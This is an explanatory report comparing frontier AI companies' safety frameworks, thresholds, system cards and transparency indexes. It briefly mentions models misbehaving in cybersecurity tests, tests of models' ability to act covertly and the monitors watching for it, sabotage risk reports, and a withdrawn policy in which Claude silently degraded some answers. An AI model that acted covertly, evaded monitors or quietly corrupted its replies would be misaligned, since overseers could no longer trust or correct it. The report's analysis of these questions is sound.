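Twelve companies, many of them direct competitors, have published safety frameworks with much the same outline. In a typical framework, the company names a danger, describes how capable a model would have to be to cause it, promises to test for that ability, and lists the protections it would add if the model had it. Near the end, the company explains who decides and what it will tell the public. This shared outline is the best evidence that safety signals have a grammar.

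### The shared outline

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR identified nine elements in the frameworks and counted how many of the twelve had each. All twelve include safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the text. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state when or how often the company will test, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven promise tests thorough enough to bring out everything the model can do. Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi company.

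The elements also have a natural order, from risk domain to threshold, evaluation, safeguard, decision and disclosure. A test score means little until the reader knows which threshold it counts towards, and nobody can judge a safeguard without knowing which danger it addresses. Someone who knows the order can follow an unfamiliar framework and notice when a step is missing, such as when a threshold has no test.

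Readers can sometimes work out what a company has committed to do next. OpenAI's promise about its "High" level, for example, commits it to holding back any future model that reaches High if the safeguards fail. Readers can draw this conclusion before the model exists, much as English speakers can understand a sentence they have never seen.

Lawmakers have begun to require parts of the same outline. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use. The EU Code calls for measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. In the passages METR quotes, neither text specifies where a threshold should lie, so companies cover the same topics but choose their own thresholds and measures.

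Some frameworks fit the outline badly. Cohere's has no capability thresholds and covers matters such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Even companies that follow the outline closely disagree about which dangers to include. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. If tests showed that a new model was alarmingly good at changing people's minds, the result would fall under Google DeepMind's framework but not OpenAI's.

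### "Critical" in five frameworks

In the three best-known frameworks, some levels refer to protections and others to model capabilities. An AI Safety Level (ASL) in Anthropic's policy is a set of protections. OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do, as do Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and the Tracked Capability Levels added in its current text. One company's use of ASL-3 is therefore not directly comparable to another's rating of a model as High.

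The word "critical" appears in five of the frameworks that METR quotes. OpenAI uses it for the upper of its two levels, reserved for unprecedented dangers. Google DeepMind uses it in the name of every Critical Capability Level, including the first level for weapons. Amazon has Critical Capability Thresholds and promises to apply appropriate safeguards when a model crosses one. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk.

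Microsoft and OpenAI both have High and Critical levels but draw the line between them in different places. Microsoft would rate a model Critical if the model made it much easier for someone with little skill to produce a known biological weapon. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps novices with known threats. A customer who assumed the levels meant the same thing at both companies would think Microsoft's model was more dangerous, even if the two models were identical.

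### A model that might help with a biological weapon

Suppose that a new model can probably give serious help to someone with a science degree who wants to make a known pathogen and release it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers this case in version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as its current text in December. So do OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, here in version 3.0. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

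| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production | High (biological and chemical) | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| Whom the model helps | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What counts | Significant help with weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Meaningful help with known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Extra expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
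| What it triggers | ASL-3 protections or better | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before release | Stronger security and deployment safeguards |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |

The three companies come close to a shared vocabulary on this danger. All three would probably catch this model, and they would respond in similar ways, with protections against users who ask for dangerous help and against thieves who might steal the model. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, for instance, include programs called classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, and rewards for outsiders who find ways round them.

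The differences would matter for a borderline model. OpenAI counts any meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give, so a new model can qualify even if last year's chatbots were nearly as helpful. Anthropic gives no such baseline for this threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which includes how many people would try to cause harm as well as how much the model would help them, so its staff could judge a model quite helpful and still place it below the threshold.

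At all three companies, insiders make the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision in most cases. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect directors, must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the danger that other companies' models already pose. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. Google DeepMind's text is the least informative about this. Stelling and colleagues scored it 11% for risk governance, compared with 35% for OpenAI and 49% for an earlier version of Anthropic's policy.

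OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that could help experts develop a biological weapon that does not yet exist. Its framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Anthropic's nearest threshold covers a model that could help a team with millions of dollars make a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists, as it would otherwise have to. For such a model, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on how to detect an attack. It recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, including protection against well-funded thieves, but does not commit to adopting them alone.

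Anthropic's policy contains promises to delay development, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, a term the policy reserves for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger them. A reader who knew only the common outline would expect both companies to halt development in response to the more dangerous model, but on paper only OpenAI would. The frameworks cover the same topics in the same order, but each company has its own rule for what follows when a model crosses a threshold, so readers have to learn each company's rules separately.

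### Levels applied "as a precaution"

Companies sometimes apply safeguards before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out.

OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 with Astra, a model whose hacking ability was the concern. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. By 1 September, after more tests, it believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

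OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the precautionary label led the company to begin monitoring all use of Astra with tools and to require its strictest security for work on the model. Some training and testing continued under the new controls, while a significant number of jobs stayed paused until they could meet them. Nobody could have predicted these measures from the framework alone, because OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, before working out what safeguards a Critical model would need.

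Readers can infer from a precautionary label that the company's tests can no longer rule out with confidence that the model has reached the level, and that the company has promised to act as though it had. The label does not show how likely the company thinks it is that the model has done so. If one developer applies the label at a 10% chance and another at 50%, a model with a 30% chance would carry the label only at the first, so the more cautious developer would appear to have the more dangerous model. Readers cannot correct for this unless companies publish the thresholds they use.

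A company can also take the precaution tied to a threshold without declaring that a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. Under the policy then in force, crossing it would have required a written case about the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic (2026) added that it was getting harder to rule the threshold out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which gave readers something close to the document that crossing the threshold would have required.

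### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI made the most detailed attempt to measure what the twelve frameworks commit companies to. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they sorted into four groups of equal weight. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not address, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for one that could hardly be better. One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the groups, and a second scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained.

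Scores ranged from Anthropic's 34% to Cohere's 8%, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and G42 24%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a hypothetical framework matching the best company on each criterion would score 51%. That is nearly three times the median, so most companies could improve a good deal just by copying one another.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Composite |
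|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Copying would help least with analysing and evaluating risks, which includes setting thresholds. Even the composite reached only 28% there. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. An outsider who can't locate a threshold can't tell whether a model has crossed it. Almost no company described a way of looking for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

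Companies also lost marks for discretionary wording, because Stelling and colleagues gave "we will" more credit than "we may consider". Google DeepMind scored a point lower than Meta partly because it relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", although other raters, who use broader evidence, put it ahead. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them, and often left it unclear who could veto a decision. Several judged their own risks relative to those of competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own staff than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

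The scores are low partly because the criteria are based on practices that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They scored whether a framework contained a commitment but could not assess the commitment's quality, so a company could score well with a clear threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model. They also excluded model cards and research papers because these vary so much in number and detail. As a result, companies got no credit for good practices described only in those documents.

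Scoring also took judgement, and another team might well have given 50% where this one gave 25%. Such differences could change the order of companies a point or two apart, but they would hardly close the gap between 34% and 8%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

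### How the terms have changed

Anthropic has narrowed the meaning of "ASL" twice since 2023, so a reader who learned the term then would have to relearn it. In the first version of the policy, an ASL could mean either a class of model or the safeguards around it. From October 2024 it meant only the safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used the term only for protections it already has. It no longer lists in advance the controls that a higher ASL would require, because it found such lists too rigid.

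The promise to pause has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

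Version 3.4 promises a delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

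An outsider with the right access could have checked the old promise by finding out whether the protections were in place. To check the new one, they would also need to know what Anthropic believes about its competitors' unreleased models. The policy also does not promise a pause in a close race against careless rivals, when a company would be under the most pressure to cut corners.

xAI removed thresholds from its framework altogether, or at least the specific ones. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. METR nevertheless counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, presumably because the final text still outlines "quantitative thresholds" that the company "may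 utilize". Whether xAI has thresholds depends partly on what a reader is prepared to call one.

OpenAI has also changed its scale. It rated o1-preview "medium" for biological risk, but in 2025 it reduced its levels to High and Critical. Outsiders therefore have no common scale for comparing the danger of o1-preview with that of newer OpenAI models.

A company may have good reasons for a revision, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell an improvement from a retreat without a record of the changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic keeps a better record than most. It has a changelog and publishes marked-up comparisons for many of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on thresholds that changed since the previous report, including the one for novel biological weapons.

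### Why developers want flexibility

Developers defend flexible wording mainly by arguing that nobody yet knows how to write precise rules that will last. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed so often and a fixed list might miss a new danger. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on similar grounds. OpenAI seems to have reached the same conclusion about its own framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company no longer thinks the framework, most of which dates from 2023, fits the systems it is building.

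Anthropic has also broken precise rules. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four small lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. The extra time had made the tests better, and Anthropic decided that the policy needed more flexibility and extended the interval to six months. This was probably sensible, but an outsider could check for a three-day lapse only because the rule set a precise deadline instead of requiring tests "regularly".

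The case for loosening the pause promise is different. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It has not yet faced this situation but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Critics can reply that every company in a race could make the same argument, so it would excuse all of them. Still, a promise that a company would abandon under pressure is not worth much, and readers are better off knowing the conditions under which the company would actually pause.

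Anthropic's policy now asks for strong arguments that a model is safe instead of fixed lists of controls. The company acknowledges that this has a drawback for readers, because developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. OpenAI's promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" has the same problem. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic objects that the framework sets no level of assurance for its safeguards and is therefore not much of a commitment.

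Even a precisely worded threshold can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic considers its threshold for automating AI research crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. The company has revised the definition twice since version 3.0 and concedes that the threshold has been hard to define precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the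 company's early-warning threshold.

A company can commit to firm consequences even if it is uncertain about its tests. It could reserve the right to adopt better tests and still promise that once it concludes a model has crossed a threshold, it will not release the model without specified protections. OpenAI's rule for its High level comes fairly close to this, though it doesn't define "sufficiently".

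### The second framework

Readers can also consult the wrong document, because Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a second framework written for legal compliance. Anthropic's, the Frontier Compliance Framework, appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because it was more comprehensive, but Anthropic (2026) describes that policy as voluntary.

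The two kinds of document can use the same term differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning, which covers dangers such as threats to human existence. The company leaves the legal definition to its compliance documents. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophe can be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses "severe harm", which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people could be a catastrophe under California's law but fall short of severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

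The choice of document also affects the legal consequences of breaking a commitment. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law or face a fine. A journalist who found Anthropic departing from its Responsible Scaling Policy could report that, but would have to check the company's SB 53 framework, and probably ask a lawyer, before calling it a breach of the law.

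## Model cards, system cards and risk reports

A company uses its safety framework to explain what it would do about a dangerous model. To learn whether a particular model is dangerous, and how the company found out, readers need the card that comes with that model.

### From two pages to two hundred

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages covering matters such as intended use, training data, test results and ethical considerations. The card would report results separately for different groups of people. In their example card for a model that detected smiles in photographs, a buyer could look up how often the model was wrong for older men.

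A model card works well for a model with one use. A chatbot has too many uses to list briefly, and its developer usually adds filters and account rules that change what people can get from it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card that covered some of these protections as well as the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long and shows why the difference between a model and the system built around it matters. The two models have identical weights, but Fable is available to everyone and blocks many requests about biology and hacking, while Mythos is for vetted customers and blocks fewer. When Fable's filters catch a request about hacking, they usually pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An ordinary user therefore gets roughly the older model's hacking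 ability. Tests of the new model alone would not reveal this.

Most model cards are much shorter, and many have gaps. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often neglected limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. The largest companies, by contrast, now tend to describe their tests at length and say very little about what went into the model.

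### How one document depends on another

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers all its models as of 15 July, and the September card describes how Mythos 5.1 changes that assessment. The report's argument about misalignment (roughly, models acting against their developer's intentions) has eight numbered claims, and in the card Anthropic revisits those that need an update.

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to beat an earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview, on Anthropic's tests of this ability. On one test, its success rate was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high. Anthropic decided that the claim was not significantly weaker, partly because it now uses a stronger model to watch for such behaviour. The card gives the new results and Anthropic's conclusion, but the full argument that Claim 1 belongs to is only in the report, which does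 not include those results.

Readers also need both documents to interpret the overall rating. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but it was less sure of them. A reader who compared only the ratings could easily conclude that Anthropic had found the newer models more dangerous.

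Developers sometimes redact evidence that outsiders would need to check a claim. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The card refers readers to measurements in the August report for the evidence, but Anthropic removed many of those measurements from the public version.

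Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next model, Mythos 5.2, in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, rejected it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. That range includes the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, and readers can't check from the public documents which end is closer to the truth.

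OpenAI's documents depend on one another too. Before it released Astra, OpenAI explained that a model is Critical for hacking if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI promised more details of its tests in the system card. In that card, OpenAI (2026) announced Astra's broad release as a Critical model, so readers also need the framework to find out what safeguards such a model must have.

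Companies also edit cards after release. OpenAI added a note to the Astra card on 22 September because it had updated some of its alignment tests, and added another on 29 September. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June and two days later corrected figures labelled with the wrong model's name. Both companies list their changes, but a critic who quotes a card still needs to give the version's date.

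### One claim from test to release

In the September card, Anthropic claims that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. A model would cross that threshold if it could substitute for the rare specialists now needed to develop such weapons. This claim is a useful example because Anthropic explains it in unusual detail.

The evidence comes from people as well as automated tests. Experts in biology and chemistry developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). In a defensive exercise, five biologists, working with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus.

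For one automated test, Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model had to study measurements of RNA sequences, predict how other sequences would score, and design better ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people with skills in biology and machine learning. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because Dyno has not published the data, to prevent models from learning the answers in training. Outsiders also cannot inspect the experts' attack scenarios, which Anthropic should not publish.

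A poor result is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a good one. Anthropic mostly gave the experts an earlier version of the model without its usual safeguards, along with web search and research tools. In the RNA test, it ran the model eight times with a two-hour limit, then eight more times with a 24-hour limit and with graded reports from an older model to learn from. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure with the extra time and reports, so the standard test had not shown the most it could do.

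Anthropic concedes that the version the experts used still refused or underperformed on a few tasks, and that its relevant weaknesses were probably worse than the released model's. This modestly reduced the company's confidence in its conclusion. Readers cannot tell how the released model would have done with the same experts.

The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model's help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. In the RNA test, the model's average prediction score was higher than the scores of 90% of the human participants, and one of its attempts scored higher than all of them.

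The crop exercise supports the claim less well. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease, and they scored slightly higher overall. But the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from those of the general microbiologists, and the best team of generalists beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise agreed that generalists with the model had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Five teams are too few to show much, and a specialist in plant disease is not necessarily a world leader in the field. Still, readers who could see the plans might weigh this result differently.

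The CB-2 threshold has no pass mark, and Anthropic treats the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, so a model can beat most of the human participants without crossing it. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it mainly because of weaknesses its testers had observed. The model rarely had new ideas, presented overoptimistic plans until someone challenged it, sometimes misreported what scientific papers had found, and stated guesses without hedging. These reasons are sensible, but readers cannot reconstruct the judgement because Anthropic does not specify how much better the model would have to be to cross the threshold.

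Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the November card, agreeing that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 but wanting to know what higher number would have crossed it. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to produce their plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, another recent model. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. An outsider cannot tell whether 30 days, or a feasibility score of 5, would have changed the decision.

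Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 but still restricted access to some biology research that could also help an attacker, as it had for Mythos 5. These restrictions added to its existing protections against known weapons. The card has a section on attempts to break the safeguards against hacking, but its table of contents lists no equivalent for biology. Anthropic refers readers back to the risk report for why the remaining risk from known weapons is "low, but still not negligible".

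The release decision is the hardest step to reconstruct. Readers know what Anthropic decided and, from its policy, who makes such decisions, but they do not learn from the card's biological section whether anyone at the company argued for a different decision or what evidence would have delayed the launch.

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a way to assess claims like this. A reader scores the document from 0 to 4 in eight categories, with the most weight on safeguards and the risk that remains after them. The reader separately labels their confidence in the evidence, because a company can document a claim carefully without releasing the evidence for it. The CB-2 claim would probably score well for documentation and get a "medium" label for evidence, which Samadi uses when readers can inspect the methods but much of the evidence is internal.

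### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Each indicator has a definition and an example of a disclosure that would satisfy it. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and what happens once people use it. Only some indicators concern safety tests, so a company could publish excellent tests and still get a low score.

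*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score halved, and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds.

The fall in the average exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised the indicators for the first time, adding new topics and making several existing indicators harder to satisfy. It also included four companies for the first time, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall from 58 would have been about half as large.

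The share of companies that agreed to write reports for the Index also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from information that companies first disclosed in these reports. Part of the fall in scores therefore reflects companies' unwillingness to write them, although a company that won't answer researchers' questions has arguably become less transparent.

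Some of the decline comes from reduced disclosure rather than the method. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how the models affect society. Ten of the 13 companies gave none of the key information on environmental impact, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored nothing for basic information about their models, such as size.

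Developers disclose more about tests of abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions may look more capable than it is. Anthropic addresses this problem in one test by using unpublished RNA data.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) was still the latest edition in early December 2026. Its list of models includes Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, which newer models have since overtaken. The scores are now better evidence of how companies behaved in 2025 than of what they disclose today.

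### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental. This is a weak excuse, since the public could already use the model, and calling it experimental would not make a dangerous ability safer. Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers later questioned whether the delay was consistent with Google's public commitments. Google's published results showed that the model had reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels but had set off an early warning for hacking.

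xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one in August. In the meantime, its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks said that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but outsiders could not see the results. These turned out to matter, because Grok 4 had scored above human experts on tests of biological knowledge such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

Other companies left out some documents altogether. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. This may be reasonable if a more capable model already has a card, but it lets the company decide which releases need one. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 but did publish a model card, which Samadi uses as a source, so whether Meta's documentation was "missing" depends on which document a reader expected.

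A reader who finds no card on release day cannot tell whether the company skipped the tests, got bad results or is slow to write up its findings. Whatever the reason, the delay means customers start to build on the model before they can read about its faults.

Google and xAI published cards at launch for their next big releases, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, in November 2025. Under California's SB 53, publishing a card late can now violate the law as well as the developer's promise.

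### Whether silence implies bad news

Economists have argued that outsiders can learn from silence. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, and buyers know this, almost every seller will disclose. This is often called *unravelling*.

Suppose AI developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its score and can prove it for free. If nobody publishes, customers will assume that each developer scores 50, so those above 50 will publish to show that they are better. The remaining developers average 25, so those above 25 will publish too. This continues until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish, and customers can assume that any developer that stays silent has the lowest score.

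The Index suggests that this has not happened. On many indicators, most companies disclose nothing, and they seem to suffer little for it. The five Frontier Model Forum members it scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the lowest scores but have little reason to aim for the highest.

The argument fails partly because disclosure can be expensive. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, developers scoring below 20 will stay silent. If it costs 30 points, all those below 60 will stay silent, including some that are better than average.

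Anthropic drew criticism in June 2026 when it disclosed that Claude would quietly give worse answers to some requests related to building advanced AI, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. The disclosure let outsiders object to a bad policy, but a rival might conclude from the episode that keeping such a measure secret is safer.

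The cost of disclosure also makes it harder to tell what kind of bad news a company is withholding. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its training data. A company that won't list its sources may fear lawsuits from authors, in which case readers can infer very little from the omission about whether its models are safe.

Unravelling also depends on customers knowing that the developer has something to disclose. If a quarter of developers have never run a test, and customers cannot tell which, those that ran it and scored below about 33 can stay silent and pass for developers that never ran it. xAI could have done this until Hendrycks said that the company had tested Grok 4, which gave readers better grounds for suspicion.

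The requirement that developers be able to prove their scores is an even bigger problem. Outsiders can check that a card exists and that its numbers add up, but they cannot check most of the steps behind a claim like Anthropic's about CB-2. A developer with bad results can therefore publish a card in which weak tests or vague thresholds make the model look safe, rather than stay silent or admit the results. In that case, customers who punish silence will get more cards, but the cards will not necessarily be more honest.

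Finally, customers have to notice what developers leave out. In a laboratory game, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that players who received no information were not suspicious enough of those who had withheld it. Companies that buy AI may be more careful than these players. Stanford CRFM found that developers who sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as other developers for disclosing what went into their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions, though these developers may also have less to hide about their data.

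An omission is most informative when the developer clearly has the information, could easily publish it and has published it before. If a company reported the results of a hacking test for its last four models and omits them for the fifth, it should expect questions. Anthropic handled a similar omission well in the September card. It explained that it had stopped running a set of automated research tests because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them, and the results no longer played a significant part in its decisions.

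## Whether different readers reach the same reading

A rater, a regulator and a hospital manager can all notice that a company has dropped a hacking test from its latest system card. The rater may mark the company down, the regulator may write to it, and the manager may decide that the test has nothing to do with patients. People with different jobs have good reason to act differently on the same information, so these responses don't count against the readability of safety signals. Readability is in doubt when informed readers disagree about what a document reports or what it commits the company to. Researchers could measure how often that happens, but hardly anyone has, so most of the evidence is indirect.

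### How to measure agreement

When readers rank the same items, researchers often measure their agreement with a *rank correlation*. It is 1 if two readers choose the same order, −1 if their orders are reversed, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Suppose two critics rank five restaurants and disagree only about which is third and which is fourth. To calculate Spearman's correlation, the usual rank correlation, we square the difference between each restaurant's two ranks and add up the squares. Two restaurants differ by one place and the rest by none, so the total, D, is 2. With n restaurants, the correlation is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

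A rank correlation doesn't measure how good the critics think the restaurants are. Two critics could agree on the order even if one would happily eat at all five and the other thinks all five should be closed.

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a framework commits a company to a pause, researchers can count how often two readers give the same answer. They also have to allow for agreement by chance. If each reader says yes 90% of the time, they will agree on about 82% of questions even if they answer at random. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In this example, 82% agreement scores 0, 91% scores 0.5, and complete agreement scores 1.

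### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing to a panel of experts reading the same evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. This edition came out in July and was still the latest in early December.

Seven reviewers, all specialists in AI research or governance, graded nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, outside tests and a survey that five of the companies answered. The staff sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as safety frameworks and current harms. The reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain, and each decided which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then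 averaged the domains to get an overall score. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3 (a C+), and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the reviewers agreed. A company would average 2.0 if every reviewer gave it a C, which would suggest that the evidence is easy to interpret, but also if half gave it an A and half an F, which would suggest that the evidence is close to unreadable. Some averages also rest on fewer than seven opinions, because not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute could publish the spread of grades for each domain without naming anyone.

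The reviewers' comments give only a rough idea of where they differed. On risk assessment, two praised OpenAI for testing the widest range of dangers, while another praised Anthropic for testing whether its models scheme and whether they can do AI research. Both companies got a C+.

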